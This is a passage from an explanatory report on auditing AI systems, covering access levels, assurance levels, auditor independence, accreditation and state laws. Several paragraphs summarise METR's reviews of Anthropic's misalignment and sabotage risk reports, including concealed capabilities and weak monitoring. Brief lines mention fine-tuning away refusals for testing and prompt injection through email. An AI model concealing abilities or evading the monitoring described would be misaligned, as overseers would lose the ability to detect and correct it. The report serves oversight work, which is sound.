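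Staff interviews reveal facts that were never recorded. A loan officer might admit that nobody reads the applications on Friday afternoons, or that the only person who could switch off the assistant left in March. But people forget things, and they say less when their manager is in the room, so the assessor should interview them alone and check their answers against the records.

An assessor of this lender would probably learn more from logs and interviews than from the language model's weights, since so many of the lender's likely faults lie in documents, tools and habits. Assessing the vendor may require deeper access, because some claims about the language model itself are hard to test from outside.

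### Is access to outputs enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an assessor needs to do more than query a system and observe its outputs. An assessor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and has little basis for generalising to the rest without knowing how the model works. The assessor also can't examine the parts of the system separately. Suppose 1,000 attempts to extract another applicant's details from the lender's assistant fail. The assessor can't tell whether the language model is refusing or a filter is removing the details from its answers. If it's the filter, the protection disappears when someone loosens it.

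White-box access allows stronger tests. Assessors can use *gradients*, which measure how a tiny change to each part of the input would change the output. With gradients, they can calculate which changes might break the model rather than guess at wordings. They can also use *fine-tuning*, or training the model a little further, to remove its refusals of dangerous requests and see what it could do without them. Finally, they can study *activations*, the numbers inside the model as it handles an input, for signs of how it reached its answer.

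Casper and colleagues also want assessors to have *outside-the-box* access, which covers the code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. This helps an assessor decide what to test. For example, an assessor who learns that the lender's staff had trouble with questions about joint applications can write fifty test questions on that topic.

The argument is strongest for claims that something can't happen or will happen very rarely. It is weaker for a claim such as "at most 2% of answers are wrong", which a good sample of outputs can settle. Gradients can also lead an assessor to strings of gibberish that break the model but no applicant would type. The assessor also has to know how to use the access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a similar point about evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives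 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Whatever the access, Casper and colleagues want assessors to disclose it, so that readers can judge how thorough the search was.

### Secrets and secure enclaves

Developers have good reasons to withhold some material from assessors. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law may protect training data, that export controls may bar foreign assessors from seeing some material, and that an assessor who works for several rivals could carry information between them. The lender has a similar reason for caution, because its loan files contain the debts and incomes of people who never agreed to show them to an assessor.

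Assessors have secrets too. If the vendor can watch the tests, it can train the next model to pass them.

There are some long-established ways to protect a company's confidential information while giving an assessor access to it. The assessor can work on the company's premises or on a laptop the company monitors, under a contract with penalties for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

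A *secure enclave* is a more technical answer. It is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted from everyone outside, including the machine's owner. In principle, an assessment would go like this:

1. The vendor and the assessor agree on the testing program, including exactly which results may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an *attestation*, that it is running that program and no other.
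3. The vendor loads the encrypted model and the assessor loads the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

A secure enclave lets an assessor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the vendor the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that weren't in production. An enclave also can't prove that the model inside it is the one the vendor's customers use, so someone has to check that separately, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers. Enclaves are also little help with interviews, or with searches that the assessor didn't know to ask for in advance.

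When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against it, as financial auditors may do. Buck, who works at the safety research group Redwood, sees problems with both guessing and assuming the worst. If assessors make their best guess, a company benefits from hiding bad information. If they assume the worst, their ratings stop being accurate, and the company can tell its staff that the assessor doesn't know what is going on. A project called AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind took the ratings less seriously as a result. An assessor can avoid some of these problems by reporting both a best estimate and a list of what the company wouldn't show.

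### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an audit of a leading AI developer can give. Each higher level requires more access and relies less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
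| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
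| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several separate teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks or found a flaw in long-used cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its vendor keeps applicants' messages. At AAL-1, the auditor may have only the vendor's written statement that it doesn't. At AAL-2, the auditor can interview the engineers and read the deletion logs for a sample of the vendor's systems. This can catch a careless failure to delete messages, but not a copy in a system outside the sample. At AAL-3, the auditor can look at any storage at any time. Only AAL-4 is meant to give confidence even if the vendor would spend heavily to hide the messages.

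The important boundary is between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor can conclude, for instance, that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor can say that the audit team reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-2 also includes a check that the audited model is the one in use, which would help with the lender's worry about unannounced updates, at least on the day of the check.

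Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. To rule out secret projects, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for how the company uses its computing power, and nobody yet knows how to do this well. The auditor also needs records that prove how the company trained each model, and must be paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 also requires specialised software that is mathematically proven to work, and auditors would have to destroy sample chips to check for tampering. A government would probably have to take part. The paper's estimates were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, but both were uncertain and assumed that large investments would begin soon.

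The cost figures have "very high uncertainty", and the boundaries between levels are a matter of judgement. But the column on trust is useful even for a small assessment. The lender's assessor could fill in one line of it for each finding.

### Who pays, who chooses, who publishes?

More access doesn't make an assessor more independent, and can make it less so if the company can withdraw that access. Accreditation bodies have rules on impartiality, but a reader can learn a lot about an assessor's independence by asking about four arrangements.

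The first is payment. Suppose an honest but damaging report gives the assessor a 50% chance of losing a client whose future work would bring in $80,000 of profit. Honesty then costs $40,000 on average. If the assessor softens the report, there is a 1% chance that someone finds out and the scandal costs $1 million in lost business. That averages $10,000, so softening costs less than honesty. If the chance of discovery rises to 5%, the average cost of softening is $50,000, and honesty costs less. Most assessors never do this calculation, and many would be honest even at a loss. But firms that keep their clients will grow at the expense of those that lose them.

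The lender can also influence the result through its choice of assessor and scope. If it sounds out three firms, and each has a 30% chance of taking a lenient view, the chance of finding at least one lenient firm is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It can also hire a strict firm but leave the default model out of the scope.

An assessor's right to publish matters because if a company can block bad reports, the public will see only the good ones. The intended users should at least know whether the company could veto publication and whether it did. Some redactions, such as removing customers' names, are harmless.

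An assessor who helped design the lender's monitoring last year has a reason to find that it works, even if the lender pays nothing for the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

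The best evidence on who should pay comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants had to commission an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

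- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless errors would fall on both sides of the limit.

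Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was actually above it. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same period and reported much more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

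AI assessors face the same conflict of interest and the same temptation to report a figure just inside the limit. If the limit is 2% wrong answers and an assessor finds 2.1%, reconsidering a few ambiguous questions could turn a fail into a pass. A second team can also repeat this kind of test cheaply if the first team kept the questions and answers.

But two assessors may honestly disagree about whether the lender's managers oversee the model properly, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. Nobody can use repeat checks to punish dishonesty if they can't tell it from disagreement. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, a pool of auditors able to do the work, and a regulator that could act on the reports. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI, and few assessors are competent to examine them, so random assignment would often mean choosing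 between two or three organisations that everyone already knows.

The researchers also made all four changes together, so the experiment is strong evidence that the combination worked but much weaker evidence that changing the payment alone would work. If a central pool paid auditors a fixed fee and nobody checked their results, they might mostly do quick, careless work.

### Other ways to pay

In a version of the Gujarat system for lenders, fifty lenders might each pay $60,000 a year into a fund, raising $3 million. The fund would assign the assessors and pay a second team to redo a fifth of the assessments at half the price, which would add $300,000, or 10%. Running the fund would be harder than paying for it, because someone would have to decide which firms qualify and resist lobbying from both sides. A newly assigned assessor would also spend the first weeks learning how the lender works,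 and a lender with an unusual system might get an assessor who has never seen one like it.

The people who rely on the report could pay instead. The investor buying the lender's loans would want to know about any problems before the purchase. But if there are several investors, each may wait for another to pay, and the one who does will want to keep the findings private. Applicants can't realistically commission an audit. An insurer that covers the lender against claims also wants to know the risk, but mainly the risk of a payout rather than of harm to applicants.

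A government can fund assessments from taxes and give its assessors legal powers, but it has to compete with AI companies for staff, and its priorities change with elections. A non-profit funded by donors doesn't need the companies' money, but it depends on the donors' continued interest and, often, on the companies' willingness to give it access.

The simplest reform is to have the company keep paying the assessor but give it less leverage over them. The lender could appoint an assessor for five years, with no right to dismiss them early, and have its board or its investors, rather than the head of lending, choose the firm. The assessor would no longer risk losing the contract every year, but the lender could be stuck with a poor assessor. The assessor would also still be tempted to please the lender in year five, when the contract is up for renewal.

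In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it would have some interest in AI's reputation regardless of who paid for the evaluations.

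### The case for internal validators

Being external does not make an assessor better at finding faults. A validator on a lender's staff can ask the data team directly why 10,000 loans are missing, without first negotiating a contract or working out how to protect company secrets. The validator can also stop a launch if the company has given them the standing that effective challenge requires.

Buck suspects that third parties should generate only a small part of the facts that matter to a risk assessment at an AI company, and that the company should report the rest. On this view, testing a system and judging the overall evidence are different jobs, and one organisation needn't do both. For example, no outside team could easily have done the search through 481 million transcripts.

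Companies can also publish their internal critics' reviews. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with two reviews of its argument, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. Readers can compare the two, and staff who know that outsiders will read their review have a reason to be careful.

The weakness is that the company employs them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who accuse it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, says the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

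The lender's best use of a limited budget is probably a strong internal validator, plus an outsider who repeats a sample of the validator's work and interviews the validator in private. The validator should report to the board, and the head of lending should have no say in the validator's pay or dismissal. An investor who has never met the validator still needs the outsider, because the investor may not be able to tell from the reports whether the validator was afraid to raise problems.

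### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly concerns *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It is built much like an assurance case, with eight main claims. These include that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that severe misalignment of an unknown kind is very unlikely. Others are that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if it were wrong. The overall conclusion was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

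METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had supplied other material as well as an unredacted report.

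METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The public version left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

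A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate, but it would mislead almost everyone who read it because it would leave out why the models were safe. Good safeguards might keep better models safe too, but if the models were safe because they weren't capable enough to cause harm, the finding will become less reassuring as they improve.

METR's criticism also deserves more trust than its agreement that risk was low. The reviewers couldn't check whether the internal report was accurate or complete, so their agreement depends partly on Anthropic's honesty and diligence. Their criticism depends on these much less, because Anthropic supplied the unflattering examples itself, and a company has little reason to invent evidence that its own monitoring is weak.

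In a similar case in May, METR (2026) reviewed another section of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk that a model could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report, which rested partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

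Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes but did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can still affect what an assessor decides to write, and readers would never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

The terms have since changed. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access comparable to an employee's and, among other conditions, required evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic has given up its veto but can still require redactions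 in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Deeper access led to a less open report in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report, a broader right than it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*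 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Buck calls this kind of work "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. An assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion, and readers have to trust the assessor because they can't follow the reasoning. Companies may also share more if outsiders can't rank them against each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Buck describes it as deliberately very hard to use for comparing them.

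That relies heavily on METR's independence, which some people doubt. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has.

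METR's criticisms are some evidence that friendship hasn't silenced it, though nobody knows what a team of strangers would have written. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't revoke their access because it dislikes their findings.

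## Who assesses the assurance providers?

In most places anyone can sell AI assurance, whereas bank examiners get their authority from the law and company auditors need a licence. The UK government admits in its roadmap that the quality of what British firms offer is "currently unclear". An investor who reads a report on the lender therefore has to judge the assessor too, usually without being able to repeat the work.

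### The chain from UKAS to the lender

The most developed way to check assessors is a chain in which each organisation assesses the one below it. Suppose the lender wants a certificate for the way it manages AI:

1. The lender sets up a management system to meet ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI.
2. A *certification body*, such as BSI (the British Standards Institution), audits the lender against that standard and issues the certificate.
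3. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses whether BSI is competent and impartial enough to do this.
4. Accreditation bodies from other countries review UKAS.

According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, ISO/IEC 42001 covers areas such as leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement. In practice, the lender has to write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, and assess the risks to its business and the effects on applicants. It also has to audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

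BSI has to meet two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules on competence, impartiality and consistency for all bodies that certify management systems, in any field. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including technical competence. An auditor with ten years' experience of factory quality control may not know what drift is, or think to ask how the lender would notice it.

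UKAS assessors also observe certification bodies' auditors in person. In autumn 2025, UKAS was carrying out these "witnessed assessments" in the UK, the US, China and India. They provide better evidence than a procedures manual, although auditors probably take more care when they are being watched.

A longer chain gives the investor more reason to trust the certificate, but it doesn't extend what the certificate covers.

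### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

In the back-test, the lender's model predicted 20 defaults among self-employed borrowers, but there were 52. The lender could have held a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate the whole time, because it had a policy on validation, someone responsible for it and a back-test on schedule. The certificate would have been some evidence that the lender would find and fix such an error, but no evidence that the model was accurate. The certificate also doesn't show that a model is fair, because the standard sets no minimum impact ratio or maximum error rate.

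Even people who work with the standard blur this distinction. UKAS described ISO/IEC 42001 as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent and aligned with recognised principles" when it announced its first accreditation. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) told manufacturers that they could now get independent assurance about "their AI systems".

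The public may be even more confused. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools had to be certified before going on sale. The paper, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, draws on interviews with 15 professionals and experts in assurance, standards and training. Several criticised ISO/IEC 42001 for checking whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said a company could satisfy some of its criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

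At the lender, for example, an impact assessment might be a page filled in in one morning or the result of a month of talking to rejected applicants. A good auditor would notice the difference, but the interviewees thought the standard was too vague to guarantee that two auditors, even within finance, would judge the same assessment alike.

The certificate also stays valid much longer than most test results. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification normally runs for three years, with auditors visiting at least once a year. That is reasonable for a management system, which should change slowly, but the lender's assistant might go through thirty configurations in the same period.

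### Laboratories, inspectors and people

ISO/IEC has separate standards for other kinds of assessor, so "accredited" means little until the buyer knows what the accreditation is for.

| Assessor | Standard | What the assessor does | A question it could answer at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body for management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus 42006 for AI | Audits how an organisation runs itself | Does a manager approve every change to the default model? |
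| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measures something by a stated method | How many of the assistant's 3,000 answers were wrong? |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines a product, process or installation and judges it against requirements | Can the agent, as installed, pay out a loan without approval? |
| Certification body for people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Tests individuals | Is this person competent to audit an AI management system? |

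A laboratory's accreditation covers particular kinds of test. The laboratory has to show that its methods work, estimate the uncertainty in its results and compare them with other laboratories' results where it can. An inspection body relies more on professional judgement, because it may have to decide whether an unusual installation is safe when no standard test applies.

An investor who wants to know whether a model is accurate would learn more from a laboratory accredited for that kind of test than from a management system certificate. But laboratories need agreed methods. The UK government noted in 2025 that standards for performance testing and bias audits existed but that many were new and few organisations had adopted them.

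### How far had accreditation got by late 2026?

In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to completing UKAS's pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, and 12 more were pursuing applications. The seven included Schellman, whose head asked who audits the AI auditors.

BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to get UKAS accreditation, and that the Dutch national body had also accredited it. By March 2026, it also had accreditation from the American body, ANAB (BSI, 2026). ISOQAR had received UKAS accreditation by the same month, and LRQA has it too. UKAS has since ended the pilot, and its ordinary operations team now handles the assessments.

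Accreditation now also extends to bodies that certify individual auditors. PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, says that on 18 August it became the first body UKAS has accredited to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. A year earlier, the UK government had complained that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills.

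These accreditations all cover management systems. In late 2026, a buyer could hire an accredited firm to examine how the lender governs its AI, but none of these accreditations showed that the firm could find the fault in the default model.

### The UK's three routes

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered supporting three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: qualifications for individuals, a quality mark for assessment methods, and accreditation for firms.

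*Professionalisation* means certifying or registering people. Certification usually follows a course of training. For registration, an industry authority judges someone's existing skills and experience against a professional standard. Firms could then show clients that they employ qualified staff, and newcomers would have a clearer way into the field. But the scheme needs courses and exams that barely exist, and someone has to decide where AI assurance ends and data science, cybersecurity or privacy work begins. The government thought it might be too early to set up a regulated profession.

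*Process certification* would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a firm's procedure for a bias audit. A lender comparing quotes from three firms would know that all three meant much the same thing by "bias audit", and international standards could help British firms sell abroad. The drawbacks are time, cost and rigidity. Certifying cybersecurity products under a scheme called the Common Criteria took six months to a year on average, and many companies opted out because of the cost. Assessors also combine methods differently for each client, so a firm might need several marks for one job. And a mark could lead people to think experts agree on a method when they don't, and discourage the firm from improving it.

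*Accreditation of firms* would extend the UKAS chain to more kinds of assurance. UKAS accreditation is recognised internationally, and buyers can already search for accredited certification bodies through UKAS's CertCheck service. Extending it would be difficult because "AI assurance" covers everything from reading policies to attacking chatbots, and there are few standards to accredit firms against.

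The government chose professionalisation for the near term because it judged the market too immature for the other two. Immaturity is a problem for exams too, since an examiner can't mark an answer on how to test an agent if nobody agrees how to do it. But every assessment draws on statistics, interviewing and the ability to spot suspicious paperwork, so a qualification can cover those skills before the methods are agreed. A bigger weakness is that a qualified person can still do a bad job, particularly if their employer allows three days for three weeks' work. Only a check on the firm or the finished assessment would catch that.

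Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, indicates what a qualification would have to cover. It found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Governance auditors need more skill in leadership and strategy, and technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex systems. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

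### What the consortium has done

The roadmap promised a consortium to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance profession. The consortium launched nine months later, in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS, the chartered institute for IT, chairs it with support from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. TechUK, a technology trade association, leads the group that represents industry.

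In its first year, the consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that each kind of assurance work requires, and identify the information assessors need from their clients. Identifying that information should make it harder for a company to call an ordinary request for records unreasonable. A certification scheme would come later, probably starting with AI auditors.

These are sensible first steps, but a voluntary code can't stop a bad assessor from trading. The consortium's membership also creates awkward incentives. BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered before it took the chair, and it already offers a certificate in AI ethics. TechUK's members include companies that will buy assurance and would probably prefer it to be quick. Someone has to represent those companies, but the consortium will also need people who speak for loan applicants.

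### What do practitioners want from a profession?

Nearly all of Groves and colleagues' interviewees thought accreditation or certification would help. They broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should award the certificates. Participants from several organisations suggested that their own organisation should lead the writing of standards.

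They also doubted that a single qualification would suit everyone. One practitioner called the methods for evaluating agents "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who can back-test the lender's default model may not know how to stop its agent from obeying instructions hidden in an email. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend separate certification tracks, with some skills common to all. They think a team of specialists would usually do better than one generalist, provided the specialists can explain their work to one another. For example, a lawyer has to explain what counts as discrimination before a statistician can measure it.

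The interviewees were split on whether to adopt imperfect standards now. Some thought any standard would get companies used to outside scrutiny. Others feared that a weak one would make assurance a formality and make it harder for the profession to gain credibility. New York's hiring law, which came up in several interviews, offers evidence for both views, because it has made bias audits a recognised product but many of the published audits are poor.

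Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet". Fifteen interviews are good evidence of what people in the field disagree about, but they can't show whether certified assessors do better work. Many of the interviewees would also benefit professionally if certification became normal.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI assessors. Neither law requires anyone to have an AI system audited, though Illinois's SB 315 does.

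SB 813 creates a status called *independent verification organisation*. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how assessors can earn and lose this status. The agency must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and can explain how it measures risk. The company under assessment may pay the assessor a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

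An earlier draft of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to California State Assembly staff. The final law sets criteria for assessors and leaves the standards for AI systems to others. Under an even earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Dropping the presumption removed a strong reason for companies to seek certification, but it also removed a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

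AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law more broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits. If an investor hired someone to count the assistant's wrong answers before buying the lender's loans, that person probably wouldn't need to register.

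To register, an auditor has to supply:

- contact details, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words;
- the California laws it audits against;
- any certificates or accreditations it holds;
- its standard procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate.

Registered auditors can't audit their own work. They can't assign anyone who, while employed by the client in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, and it can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants meet the independence requirements by following their own professional rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against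 them.

The law requires auditors to be competent but doesn't require the agency to test them. A firm with a plausible written procedure and no ability to find faults could register, and might stay registered for years if its clients were happy. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement, but firms must also display their registration numbers in advertisements, and customers may well mistake the numbers for an endorsement.

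Registration fees could keep small assessors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that fee more easily than a three-person non-profit.

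The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, while OpenAI supported them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the alliance feared California would create its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair worry for an assessor who works in several states, though SB 813 requires the agency to follow existing standards where practicable.

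### Virginia's study

Virginia considered going further. The bill described in VPAP's *HB797* (2026) would originally have let verification organisations apply for a state licence, but the version that passed ordered only a study. The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for these organisations was feasible and what effect it would have. The commission had to consider licensing only if it recommended such a framework, and its report was due by 1 November 2026.

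The legislature budgeted $25,000 for the study, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That might pay for a few weeks of an expert's time. The commission was to examine the size of the risks, ways to measure them, existing standards, other states' practices and the cost of a scheme, so it could hardly have done much original research.

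### An auditor of auditors

Registers and accreditation mostly establish whether an assessor is fit to begin work. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" to examine the work afterwards. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the US Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accounting firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. By law, it must publish a report on every inspection. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes this requirement as unique among US regulators with inspection powers. The AI version of the PCAOB would also be a non-profit. A government would give final approval to its standards,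 and it could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues would add graded certificates for auditors, with endorsements for specialties.

An inspector at such a body might choose one of last year's audits of the lender and ask for the test questions, the assistant's answers and the marks. The inspector could re-mark a sample of the answers and check whether the auditor had followed up the nine errors or only counted them. California's requirement to keep evidence for ten years would make this possible for covered audits there, but the law doesn't create an inspector to review that evidence.

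Inspectors are more likely to find bad reports if they examine more files. If 10 of an auditor's 100 reports are seriously wrong and the inspector examines five at random, the chance of finding at least one bad report is 42%. With 20 files it is 90%. Inspectors can raise their chances by choosing files that look suspicious, such as those with results just inside the limit, but then they can't use the share of bad reports in their sample to estimate the share in the auditor's work overall.

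The PCAOB also shows how such a body might go wrong. According to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, there is reason to suspect that the board is under pressure to overlook failings at the largest accounting firms. An AI inspector could face even more pressure because there are so few competent assessors. If only three firms can examine the most capable models, revoking one firm's accreditation leaves two. The inspector would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts, so its staff might have to inspect former colleagues' work.

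Another objection is that inspection could start too early. An accounting inspector can compare an audit with detailed rules on how to do one, whereas an AI inspector would have to write many of the rules first. If it wrote them too early, auditors might keep using a poor method because the inspector expected it. Starting with the least disputed matters would reduce this risk. For example, an inspector does not need a settled theory of AI evaluation to object when an auditor reports 600 test answers but can produce only 400.

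A simpler step would not need a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of the quality of audits and auditors, and publish the results. An auditor could not lose its licence over a bad review, but buyers could read the review before signing a contract.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the work

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that, besides inspecting, would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. Like the plants in the Gujarat experiment, these companies would no longer pick their own auditor. Steady assignments might also help new audit firms, which find it hard to win clients without a track record.

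The obvious weakness is that, if joining is optional, a company that expects a bad report can stay out and hire a friendlier firm. Customers could refuse to accept any other kind of audit, but many of them would have to act together.

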